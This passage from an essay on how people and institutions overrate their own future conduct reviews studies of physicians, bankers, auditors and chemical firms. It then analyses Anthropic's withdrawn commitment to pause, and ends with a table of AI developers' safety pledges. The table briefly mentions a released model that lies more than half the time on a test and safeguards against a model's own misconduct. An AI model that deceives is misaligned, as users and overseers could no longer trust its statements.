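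A later survey by Deborah Korenstein and her colleagues, of 590 physicians and trainees at the Mount Sinai group of hospitals, found a smaller gap. According to KevinMD, a website for physicians, 35.6% said that accepting lunches or gifts influenced their own prescribing, and 52.2% said it influenced their colleagues'. The difference was 17 percentage points, compared with 45 in the earlier survey. The researchers recruited people at departmental lectures, so the sample may have been unusually academic.

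*Japanese Practicing Physicians' Relationships with Pharmaceutical Representatives* (Saito, Mukohara and Bito, 2010), a national survey of 1,411 doctors, found that most thought promotions were unlikely to influence anyone's prescribing, but that their colleagues were more susceptible than they were. They believed this even though other research suggests that East Asians feel less superior than Westerners do. Doctors who often met sales representatives and took their gifts felt just as immune as those who rarely did. *Interaction and medical inducement between pharmaceutical representatives and physicians* found the same belief about colleagues in all 15 studies it reviewed.

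### Whether the gifts work

To find out whether doctors are too generous to themselves or too harsh on their colleagues, researchers need to know what the doctors prescribed.

Orlowski and Wateska (1992), in *The effects of pharmaceutical firm enticements on physician prescribing patterns*, studied two drugs whose makers had invited doctors on free trips to company symposiums at holiday resorts. The researchers tracked pharmacy stock of each drug for 22 months before its symposium and 17 months after. Average use rose from 81 units to 272 for one drug and from 34 to 87 for the other. These changes differed significantly from the national pattern at large hospitals. Yet most of the doctors who went had believed such trips wouldn't change what they prescribed.

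Many larger studies have had similar results. *Are financial payments from the pharmaceutical industry associated with physician prescribing?* (Mitchell, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 36 studies containing 101 analyses. In 89 of the analyses, doctors who received payments prescribed more of the payer's drugs, more brand-name drugs or more expensive ones, and no study found only null results. However, 21 of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and companies may prefer to pay doctors who already like their products. That preference can't easily explain the nine studies in which the timing also fitted an effect of the payments. According to the paper on cancer drugs, several studies designed to separate cause from correlation also strongly suggest that payments change prescribing. But a more recent review, *Associations between pharmaceutical industry interactions with physicians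 and chronic nonmalignant pain management*, concludes that its studies of pain treatment don't establish causation.

Even if gifts change prescribing on average, the 61% of residents who claimed to be unaffected could be right, because the whole effect might come from the other 39%. To rule this out, researchers have to compare each doctor's belief with the same doctor's prescriptions, as Lieb and Scheurich (2014) did in Bavaria in *Contact between Doctors and the Pharmaceutical Industry*. They found no significant difference in prescribing between the 66 doctors who felt that sales representatives influenced them at least occasionally and the 91 who felt this rarely or never happened. For patented brand-name drugs, for example, the averages were 1.2 and 1.1 prescriptions per patient.

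The doctors' prescriptions were more informative than how they felt. Among doctors who never attended industry-sponsored courses, generics made up 83% of spending on drugs that had a generic version, compared with 76% among those who did attend. Doctors who distrust drug companies may both avoid the courses and prefer generics, so the courses may not have caused the difference. Only 11.5% of the doctors contacted took part, and a sample of 160 could easily miss a modest effect. But if the doctors who felt immune were immune, and the rest weren't, we would expect at least some sign of it in their prescriptions.

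Doctors are therefore probably too confident about their own immunity, although nobody has measured by how much. *Public perceptions of physician-pharmaceutical industry relationships and trust in physicians* reports that 56% of the Japanese public thought restaurant meals influenced prescribing, compared with 10.5% of physicians. Prescribing records mostly support the public's view that some influence exists, though the public may overestimate it.

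### What bankers think of their competitors

In three surveys, the law firm Labaton Sucharow asked finance professionals whether their colleagues and their competitors were likely to have done something illegal or unethical to get ahead. The results appear in Thomas's *Corporate Integrity at a Crossroads* (2012), Labaton Sucharow's *Wall Street in Crisis* (2013), and University of Notre Dame and Labaton Sucharow's *The Street, The Bull and The Crisis* (2015).

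| Year | Respondents | Misconduct likely among competitors | Misconduct likely among colleagues | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 500 senior staff, US and UK | 39% | 12% | 27 points |
| 2013 | 250 staff, US | 52% | 24% | 28 points |
| 2015 | 1,223 staff, US and UK | 47% | 23% | 24 points |

The sponsor, Labaton Sucharow, had an interest in the results. It represents whistleblowers who report misconduct to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, which can pay them a reward. The firm can expect more clients if bankers believe misconduct is common and know they can be paid for reporting it. All three reports promote the SEC's whistleblower programme.

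The firm that sponsored the surveys would benefit from a high figure for suspected rule-breaking, which is a good reason to be careful with its claim that suspicion of colleagues nearly doubled between 2012 and 2015. The surveys also covered different groups. The first included only senior staff, while the last included junior staff, who tend to be more suspicious. In the 2013 survey, 35% of people with ten years' experience or less thought their colleagues had probably broken the rules, compared with 16% of those with more than 20 years. Much of the apparent rise could therefore come from asking different people. The firm's interest is a weaker reason to doubt that people suspect competitors more than colleagues, because the firm would benefit from a high figure for either group.

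Jordan Thomas of Labaton Sucharow wrote the 2015 report with Ann Tenbrunsel, one of the researchers behind the negotiation experiments. They argue, based on that gap, that people probably understate misconduct at their own companies, so people's views of competitors may be the most accurate picture of the industry.

### One company and several competitors

The gap does not by itself support that conclusion, because the question was about "competitors" in the plural. If each firm independently has a 23% chance of misconduct, the chance that at least one of a firm's rivals misbehaves is 41% with two rivals and about 54% (1 − 0.77³) with three. The survey's figure of 47% lies between these, so bankers could be fair to their competitors and still give the answers they gave. The 2012 figures fit four rivals. If each has a 12% chance of misconduct, the chance that at least one misbehaves is 40%,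 almost exactly what the survey found.

This calculation shows only that the gap could arise without bias. The survey's percentages are the shares of respondents who thought misconduct likely, not the probability that it occurred. Some respondents may also have read "competitors" as competitors in general, in which case the number of rivals shouldn't matter. Most banks have many more than three rivals. With ten rivals acting independently, the chance that at least one misbehaves is 93%, so if everyone had taken the question to mean "at least one competitor", many more than 47% should have answered yes. But misconduct can spread through an industry. If all firms broke the rules together or not at all, the chance would stay at 23% no matter how many rivals there were.

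The survey of residents may have a similar problem. If about 39% of doctors are open to influence, a resident can truthfully say that she is unaffected and that other physicians, as a group, are affected. Some of the 45-point gap may therefore come from the wording. Asking people what percentage of doctors or firms in their position gave in to the pressure would remove the ambiguity, because researchers could compare the average answer directly with what people said about themselves.

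The 2012 survey has better signs that bankers judged their own companies leniently. Although 26% had seen wrongdoing at work or knew of it first-hand, only 12% thought their colleagues had likely broken rules to succeed. So at least 14% of respondents must have known of wrongdoing without thinking such misconduct likely. Some of them may have been thinking of offences with another motive, such as stealing from the firm. But in 2015 the two figures were almost the same, at 22% and 23%, so this sign of leniency had disappeared, though the gap with competitors remained.

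In 2015, 25% of the bankers surveyed also admitted they would probably use inside information to make $10 million if they could not be arrested for it. This suggests that not everyone in these surveys was trying to look good.

### Scientists and their peers

A Swedish survey avoids the problem of plural competitors by asking for a direct comparison. In *Bounded research ethicality*, Lindkvist, Koppel and Tinghög (2024) asked 11,050 researchers how much they followed rules for good research, such as reporting methods openly, compared with others in their field. About 44% rated themselves above their peers, 55% the same, and fewer than 1% below. On a seven-point scale, the average answer was 0.65 points above "as much as other researchers".

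If researchers rated themselves accurately on a scale with equal intervals, their differences from the average colleague would cancel out across the profession. Only a third of the researchers invited took part, and careful researchers may be more willing to answer questions about ethics. But for that to explain the whole result, the two thirds who didn't answer would have to average about 0.3 points below the midpoint, nearly a full point below those who did. It is more likely that many respondents overrated themselves relative to their colleagues.

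They also favored their own field on average: 29% thought it followed the rules more closely than other fields did, and 8% thought it followed them less closely. The average advantage they gave their field was about half the one they gave themselves. People at an AI developer may similarly extend some of their good opinion of themselves to their company.

Scientists' accounts of their own work also look too favourable compared with the published record. *The Researchers' View of Scientific Rigor* reports a survey of scientists who experiment on live animals. Of the respondents, 44% said their latest paper reported assigning animals to groups at random, but reviews generally find this in only 27% of published papers. Similarly, 18% said their latest paper reported calculating in advance how many animals were needed, compared with 0.5% of published papers. The respondents may have been unusually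 careful, so some of the difference could be real.

### Auditors who judge their own independence

Auditors check a company's accounts for the benefit of investors, but the company pays them. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. An auditor who objected to Enron's accounts therefore risked losing her firm the fees for consulting and other work as well as the audit fee.

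Moore, Tetlock, Tanlu and Bazerman (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that few auditors knowingly sell their opinions. They think a gradual process they call "moral seduction" is more common. An auditor might give a client the benefit of the doubt on a small question, then find it harder to object the following year because she would have to admit she had been wrong. If she never notices herself losing her independence, her sincere belief that she is independent is poor evidence of it.

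Their paper sets out a theory, but an earlier experiment supports part of it. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore describe it in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002). They gave 139 professional auditors five ambiguous cases and asked half of them to imagine that the company under review had hired them. The others imagined working for a different company that did business with it. On average, the first group was 30% more likely to find that the company's accounts followed the rules. The auditors had no real client or fee, so a real audit should put them under much stronger pressure, but it should also make them much more afraid of a lawsuit. The experiment shows that experienced professionals favour a client, but it doesn't show that they would fail to foresee this, because the researchers didn't ask them to predict how the client would affect them.

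An accounting firm can make this individual weakness worse. A partner who loses a large client may suffer immediately, while the damage from a lenient audit may take years to appear and then fall on the whole firm. The firm also has lawyers and lobbyists who can defend its high opinion of itself. When the SEC proposed in 2000 to restrict auditors' consulting for their clients, several of the largest accounting firms fought the proposal and denied that such work compromised their independence. Congress banned most of this consulting two years later, after Enron collapsed. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether the firms believed what they said or were protecting a profitable business, and regulators who relied on their assurances would have made the same mistake in either case.

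### An industry that promised to regulate itself

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main trade association of the US chemical industry later adopted Responsible Care, which committed its members to codes of practice in areas such as pollution and plant safety. During its first decade, the programme did not require outside inspections, and members that fell short faced little risk of punishment from the association.

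King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked. They used the toxic emissions that more than 3,000 chemical plants reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996 to compare members' plants with those of other companies, adjusting for differences such as size and type of business. The members had tended to pollute more to begin with, which should have left them more easy improvements to make, but they reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members did.

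Companies measured their own emissions, so members may have looked worse partly because they reported more honestly. But a later study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), reached a similar conclusion with different methods. They estimated that taking part in the programme raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% compared with similar plants outside it.

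The same two researchers found a much better result for accidents, estimating in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that Responsible Care reduced their likelihood by roughly two thirds. An explosion can destroy a company's plant and kill its workers, whereas most of the harm from pollution falls on people outside. Companies may therefore have kept the promises that also protected themselves. If AI developers are similar, they should be more reliable about securing their models against theft than about preventing harms that mostly affect the public.

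On average, members of Responsible Care did not clean up faster than their competitors, so it would have been a mistake to infer from membership that a company would. This is only indirect evidence about self-forecasts, because members promised to follow codes of practice and didn't predict how much they would pollute.

### From employees' forecasts to a company's

A company can overestimate itself even if each of its teams rates itself accurately. Suppose a proper safety test needs five teams to do their part, and each team accurately puts its chance of doing so under pressure at 90%. If the teams succeed or fail independently, the chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or 59%. An executive who hears "90%" from every team and gives the same figure for the company overestimates it by 31 percentage points.

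A company can also be more reliable than the people in it. In the Amsterdam experiment, only 23% of students refused the unethical request or reported the experimenter. If a company gave five such people the power to stop a release, and they decided independently, the chance that at least one would use it would be 1 − 0.77⁵, or 73%. But five people who answer to the same chief executive and own shares in the same company may all give in for the same reason. If their decisions always matched, the chance would fall to 23%.

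To have any effect, an objection must also reach someone who will act on it. In the 2015 finance survey, 19% of respondents thought their employer would probably retaliate if they reported wrongdoing, and 17% thought their leaders were unlikely to tell the authorities about a top performer's insider trading. Although 89% said they would report misconduct if they had anonymity, protection and the chance of a reward, they were predicting their own behaviour under favourable conditions. The Amsterdam students' forecasts about reporting the experimenter were far too optimistic. Leaders who take silence as a sign that all is well may therefore be basing their forecasts on a record that omits much of the bad news.

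Some people in a company face more pressure than others. Among finance professionals earning at least $500,000 a year, 23% had felt pressure at their company to compromise their ethics or break the law, compared with 9% of those earning less than $50,000. A company that averaged the forecasts of all its staff would mostly count people who face little of this pressure. At an AI developer, the few executives who can delay a valuable model are probably under the most pressure to release it, and they also make the company's public promises.

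## Anthropic's commitment to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's promise to pause is an unusually well documented case of an AI developer predicting its own conduct under pressure. The company made the promise in September 2023, when none of its models required a pause, and withdrew it in February 2026, when it was one of the leaders in the AI race. Every version of the policy is public, and several employees have publicly debated it with critics. People still disagree about whether Anthropic misjudged itself, broke its word or corrected a bad policy, and it may have done more than one.

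### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sorts AI models into safety levels, an idea borrowed from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) placed the models it had at the time at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and act without human help. Each higher level required stronger protections against theft and misuse. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it couldn't put these protections in place in time.

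Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It described its main requirements for level 3 as "difficult, binding constraints" that might matter within a year or two. It hadn't written the requirements for level 4, but promised to define that level before training a level 3 model. It was therefore predicting that it would either meet its requirements, some of which didn't exist yet, or pause.

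The board could approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic expected most changes to be "incremental", but it could imagine "a substantial loosening" in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In a footnote, it said that even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that wouldn't make it acceptable for Anthropic's to do so.

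In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic described the commitment to pause as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its own policy. Its chief executive repeated the commitment at Britain's AI summit that November. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) said that if a model showed certain dangerous abilities, Anthropic would neither release it nor train more powerful models until safeguards were in place. He also told the governments there that the policy was a prototype for regulation and "almost certainly imperfect".

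Some employees apparently went further in private. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. He says some also told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers.

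These are a critic's memories of private conversations, but Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, gave a broadly similar account. He wrote that the original policy and many employees' statements had presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than he now thinks made sense. He called this poor judgement and included himself among those who had acted poorly.

### What Anthropic removed

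Anthropic had started to loosen the policy before 2026. According to Mowshowitz, version 2 included a clause under which the company might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define each level before building models at the level below, arguing that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels. Two months later it activated its level 3 protections, while the higher levels were still largely undefined.

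After these changes, version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained the central promise, described as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without adequate safeguards.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are in the industry list, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The new version also introduced risk reports, a roadmap of safety goals and some external review.

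An appendix on competitors contains the remaining promises to delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, which at the time meant roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic will delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. That delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. If a competitor adopts a better protection that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay.

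Anthropic therefore does not promise to delay when even one careless competitor is close behind, which is when competitive pressure is likely to be strongest. It also acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

| Version | Promise to pause or delay | If a rival is less careful |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Whenever safeguards fall behind the models | No excuse for Anthropic |
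| 2 (2024 to 2025) | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Anthropic might lower its safeguards |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all close rivals are careful | No promise to delay if the rival is close |

In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) said that danger thresholds had been much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments to act, but politicians had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth.

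Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organization RAND that described the highest standard of protection against theft as "currently not possible". In the policy itself, the company added that a careful developer's pause could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

### Whether Anthropic overrated itself

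Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind, so nobody can know whether it would have paused. But its predictions about the policy itself can be compared with what happened.

Anthropic was technically right to expect that most revisions to its policy would be incremental. It made eight between 2023 and July 2026, and described only version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite. But it had also implied that it would loosen the policy substantially only in an extreme emergency, and it instead did so because of ordinary competition, an unfavourable political climate and requirements it couldn't meet alone. It had considered competition in 2023 and had said that other companies' dangerous models would be no excuse.

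Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote after the change that "we misjudged what the environment would look like at this point". He was admitting a mistake about the company's circumstances rather than its people's character, but either mistake can make a forecast too favourable. The students in Amsterdam also failed to foresee how strongly the situation would affect people.

Anthropic's record on the level 3 protections suggests that the burden of compliance mattered. The company put them in place as a precaution, without being sure that its models had crossed the threshold, and later said that it had done so at "reasonable costs". The next requirements looked far more demanding. Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the revision at Anthropic, believed that the company could protect its models from state-backed hackers in time only by pausing, potentially for years, or by restricting its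 work almost as severely as a pause would. Anthropic had kept its promise when the burden was manageable, but withdrew it before it required an extreme sacrifice, as we would expect if the company had overrated its willingness to make one.

That explanation assumes that Anthropic's leaders believed their promise to pause when they made it. Habryka doubts that senior employees were deceived about the policy, since they had drafted it and benefited from the approval it won them. If the leaders never expected to pause, the promise was closer to advertising than to a mistaken prediction of their own behavior.

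The best evidence that the commitment was sincere comes from Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher. In 2023 he told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear", and according to Mowshowitz he predicted a substantial chance that they would eventually force a pause. But Hubinger's expectations don't show what the company's leaders privately believed.

By 2025, the published promise did not match discussions inside the company. Thomas says that many employees could see early discussion of something like version 3.0 of the policy in January of that year, two months before Anthropic published version 2.1 with the old commitment still in it. Discussing a change before deciding on it is not dishonest, and the board approved this one only shortly before publication. But during that year, an outsider who relied on the published policy would have had more confidence in the promise than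 a well-informed employee.

### Whether the policy was always meant to change

Karnofsky denies that Anthropic abandoned the policy's purpose. He helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, before he joined the company, and is married to its president, so he has unusual knowledge and a strong personal interest. He argues that anyone writing the first policy of a new kind should expect to change it dramatically. He says the aims were to make companies work harder on safeguards, build agreement about the risks and give regulators something to copy, and that a long voluntary pause was never a core goal.

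Karnofsky's own record supports this. He wrote the Carnegie Endowment's 2024 primer, which suggested escape clauses. Habryka, one of his sharpest critics, agrees that Karnofsky had consistently described a weaker commitment than many Anthropic employees did. Amodei described the policy as a prototype for regulation, which also fits Karnofsky's account, and such policies later shaped laws in California and New York.

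Hubinger has similarly defended his 2023 comments, saying that they were about where the policy drew its lines and that he never claimed the lines wouldn't move. Thomas agrees that critics have taken that exchange out of context.

Habryka accepts that the policy always allowed Anthropic to revise it. He complains that people who raised this possibility "were frequently dismissed and insulted", and argues that a company can't make a firm commitment while experimenting with different commitments to see which works best. Karnofsky replies that revising the policy was hard, since he began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025 and needed a year to get it adopted.

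Mowshowitz objects more specifically that if a promise depends on what others do, the company should say so when it makes the promise. Anthropic's first policy made an exception for an extreme emergency, but its footnote about rivals suggested that the promise did not depend on them. The right to revise the policy easily covers changes to tests and thresholds, but it is much harder to read as a warning that Anthropic would stop promising to pause because its competitors might not pause.

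The regulatory argument has a similar weakness, because if Anthropic meant its promise to last only until governments acted, or to depend on their acting, it could have written that down too. Some critics add that Anthropic should have campaigned harder for a general slowdown before concluding that it had too little political support. Karnofsky thinks that if Anthropic had paused alone to raise the alarm, it would have looked deluded and helped its rivals raise money.

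### A better forecast and a broken promise

In 2023 Anthropic expected to hold to the same standard whatever its rivals did, much as the students with the spilled jigsaw expected to help whether or not others were watching. Version 3.0 of its policy explicitly makes Anthropic's conduct depend on what its rivals do. Karnofsky has written that he doesn't believe a policy like this would make any leading developer slow down significantly on its own. If he is right, version 3.0 describes Anthropic's likely behaviour more accurately than the original did.

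Several critics agree with part of this. Mowshowitz thanks Anthropic for admitting the change in advance instead of quietly breaking the policy when it became inconvenient. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thinks people should hold the company accountable for having made the promise.

These positions are consistent because a promise, unlike a prediction, invites other people to rely on it. A forecaster who discovers that she was wrong should change her forecast. A company may likewise be right to withdraw a promise it discovers was bad, but it still owes something to the people who relied on it.

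People seem to have relied on this commitment. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who were worried about safety, and to promote voluntary pledges when governments were more open to strict regulation. Thomas accepted that the policy had played some role in recruitment. He disagreed about regulation, saying that the company had hoped to make such commitments easier to turn into law by showing that they worked.

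A promise also makes the promised conduct more likely, because breaking it is embarrassing. Suppose a developer says there is a 90% chance that it will pause when its policy requires a pause, but the true chance is 50%. It then withdraws the promise, which lowers the chance to 30%, and correctly forecasts 30%. Its forecast is no longer 40 points too high, but a pause is 20 points less likely. Outsiders can plan better with the accurate forecast, but they may also be in more danger.

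Karnofsky mainly replies that the old promise itself did harm. If a finding of danger would force a company to stop for years, its employees have a strong reason to argue that the model isn't dangerous or that the existing protections are good enough. He expects them to assess risks more honestly when the consequences are less drastic. That is plausible, but the same argument could justify weakening almost any burdensome safety rule.

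### Changes after February 2026

In an update about version 3.1, released in April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. It went further in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, and wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer, even in situations that the appendix on competitors doesn't cover. The decision is still Anthropic's, and the conditions under which it promises to delay are the same as in February.

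The definition of a "highly capable" model has changed, however. Under version 3.4, one test is whether Anthropic's models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost. The other is whether the pace of AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to, for reasons that plausibly include automated research. AI that only kept progress from slowing down wouldn't meet this second test. Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it revised the definition twice in less than five months. Its remaining promises to delay therefore depend on a judgement much like the ones that made the old thresholds hard to use.

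The six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026 shows that the company can hold back a model without having promised unconditionally to do so. This is some evidence against the most cynical view, that Anthropic would never slow down when doing so put it at a disadvantage. But six weeks is far shorter than the years that Karnofsky thought the old policy might require.

Mowshowitz had written in April that he expected rivals' behaviour to become an almost universal excuse for going ahead. He promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused "for an extended period, in a way that is importantly costly". He didn't say how long or costly the pause would have to be, so people could reasonably disagree about whether the November delay counts.

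### Who predicted the change

In 2024, critics of policies like Anthropic's argued that companies would discard them once they became inconvenient. They reasoned that a developer would have to put profit first to raise enough money to stay competitive, and that nobody outside the company could make it keep its policy.

In January 2025, Greenblatt argued in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* that developers probably wouldn't be able to show convincingly that very advanced models were safe if those models arrived soon. He thought that no AI company was likely to achieve security against the most capable states if it needed to within four years. He identified one of the obstacles that Anthropic cited when it rewrote its policy 13 months later, though he didn't predict the rewrite itself.

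In 2023, Habryka opened a play-money prediction market on whether the policy's security requirements would make Anthropic stop developing more powerful models for a month or more. The market price, which serves as a probability, was 21% in February 2025 and 11% that October. By April 2026, after the policy had changed, Mowshowitz reported that it was close to zero.

The traders' apparently prescient bets were on whether Anthropic would pause, not whether it would keep its promise. The answer would be no if the company built its protections in time and never needed to pause, or if it dropped the commitments. A trader could therefore have trusted Anthropic completely and still bet against a pause. A pause could also have counted as a yes even if the company made a poor effort. One commenter worried that Anthropic might pause for a month or two, make token improvements and carry on, and put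 the chance of a pause long enough to solve the problems at about 5%.

Written forecasts from outsiders who expected the policy to hold are harder to find. Some praised it in 2023 as a good commitment to pause, but their praise doesn't show how likely they thought it was to hold. After the change, one reader of Mowshowitz's essay wrote that he himself had clearly been incompetent at judging trustworthiness. Admissions like this show that some people did expect the promise to hold, but not how confident they had been. Pessimists left more of their predictions in writing, so any comparison between them and the optimists is lopsided.

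Looking for successful predictions after the event makes this worse. When Anthropic changed the policy, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, asked people to notice that he had been right to call it empty. In the comments on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a reader searched for where Yudkowsky had written this beforehand and found nothing. Habryka replied that Yudkowsky had clearly made such predictions at a conference in 2024, in front of about 30 people. That is evidence for anyone who attended or who asks several attendees, but others can't check his exact words or how confident he was. The same reader pointed to a November 2025 essay by Mikhail Samin, *Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy*, as a warning that anyone could verify.

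Yudkowsky also asked people to count only final outcomes, and not to call him wrong when a company makes a promise it hasn't yet had to keep. That is reasonable, because an untested promise is weak evidence. But under this rule a broken pledge counts in his favour immediately, and one that still stands may never count against him. Anyone who predicts that every company will break every promise will also be right sometimes, so a fair assessment would have to include cases in which a developer did hold back, such as OpenAI's pause in August 2026.

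### How much one case should change a forecast

Suppose an observer thinks developers keep either 80% or 40% of pledges like this one, and considers the two rates equally likely. She then gives the next pledge a 60% chance of being kept. If she sees a developer withdraw a pledge, she should put more weight on the lower rate, because a withdrawal is three times as likely at that rate (60%) as at the higher one (20%). Her confidence in the lower rate rises from 50% to 75%, and her forecast for the next pledge falls to (0.25 × 80%) + (0.75 × 40%) = 50%. One withdrawal should therefore lower her forecast by 10 percentage points, which is noticeable but far from proof that such pledges are worthless.

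Even this may be too much, because the calculation assumes that she would have heard about the pledge whether or not Anthropic kept it. People have studied the pledge so closely partly because Anthropic withdrew it. If she would never have heard of it otherwise, she can learn from the case that developers sometimes withdraw important promises, but almost nothing about how often they do.

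## How well AI developers have kept their safety pledges

To estimate how often developers keep their promises, we need a list drawn up before anyone knew which promises would be kept. The White House produced one in 2023, when it persuaded fifteen AI companies to sign the same eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. Apple signed them in 2024.

### Sixteen companies and the White House

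Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the sixteen companies had done by the end of 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers scored every company on every item, using only what that company had published, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

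On average, the companies met 53% of the items. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, averaging 17%. (Wang and colleagues also give 22.9% in one place, but only the lower figure fits their scores for individual companies.) Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. They did next worst on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34%.

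A company could score zero on a promise it had kept, because the researchers counted only public evidence and only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. If the companies had quietly done half of the things for which they scored zero, they would have met about 77% of the items instead of 53%. Secrecy is especially likely to explain the low scores on preventing theft, because publishing details of a company's defences helps thieves. The chemical industry's record also suggests that companies keep promises that protect themselves, and preventing theft protects a model's owner as well as the public.

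Some scores are probably too high. Many companies passed the items on labelling AI-generated images and audio because they didn't make any such content. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The two scorers initially disagreed on 24% of their verdicts, largely because the commitments were vague. A company can easily believe it has kept a promise to advance privacy, and critics would struggle to show that it hasn't.

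The study also can't show how companies behave under pressure, because many of the items required little sacrifice or helped the business. For example, every company had reported what its models could do, which is good advertising. To find out whether developers overrate their resolve, we need to look at pledges that are bad for business to keep.

### Ten pledges and what became of them

The table below classifies ten pledges as kept, changed before they were tested, broken, or still untested. Some of the verdicts are debatable.

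| Developer | Pledge | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2023: devote a fifth of its computing power at the time to controlling superhuman AI | The team got far less and OpenAI disbanded it in 2024 | Broken in practice |
| OpenAI | 2025: add safeguards against a model's own misconduct once its hacking ability is "High" | Released such a model in February 2026 and disputed that the rule applied | Probably broken |
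| OpenAI | 2025: halt development of a "Critical" model until it has set safety standards | Stopped some work in August 2026 and continued the rest | Partly kept, at a cost |
| OpenAI | 2025: lower safeguards to match a careless rival only under strict conditions | Has not cited the clause for its first "Critical" model | Untested |
| Google DeepMind | Test again after a large gain in performance | Gave changing accounts of its tests in February 2026 | Unclear |
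| Anthropic | 2023: pause if safeguards fall behind | Withdrew the promise in February 2026 | Changed before it was tested |
| Meta | 2023: protect unreleased model weights | Published no evidence by the end of 2024 | Unknown |
| Meta | 2024: publish a safety framework | Had published one by April 2025 | Kept, at little cost |
| xAI | 2024: publish a safety framework | Published the full version six months late | Broken |
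| xAI | 2025: release no model that lies more than half the time on a test | Released one that did a week later | Broken |

The oldest dispute concerns a pledge OpenAI made in July 2023, when it set up a team to work out how to control AI that is smarter than people and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never got close to that share, according to six people familiar with its work. Leaders routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips, and OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. The New Yorker later put its share at 1% to 2%, according to Tech Brew.

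Even this isn't a completely clear breach. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 5% a year, or a percent or two at first and most of the rest in the fourth year, which ends in July 2027. On the most generous reading, OpenAI still has time to keep the promise, although it would have to give the computing power to somebody else. But few people who read the promise in 2023 would have expected OpenAI to refuse the team's requests and then close it down.

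This pledge could fail without anyone deciding to break it. OpenAI reviewed its budget for computing power every quarter, so the team had to compete for chips each time, and it only had to keep losing. In the same month that OpenAI dissolved the team, it announced a board committee that can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, as described in an update on its voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025). The company gives up nothing by granting this power until the committee uses it.

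### Disputed tests and late reports

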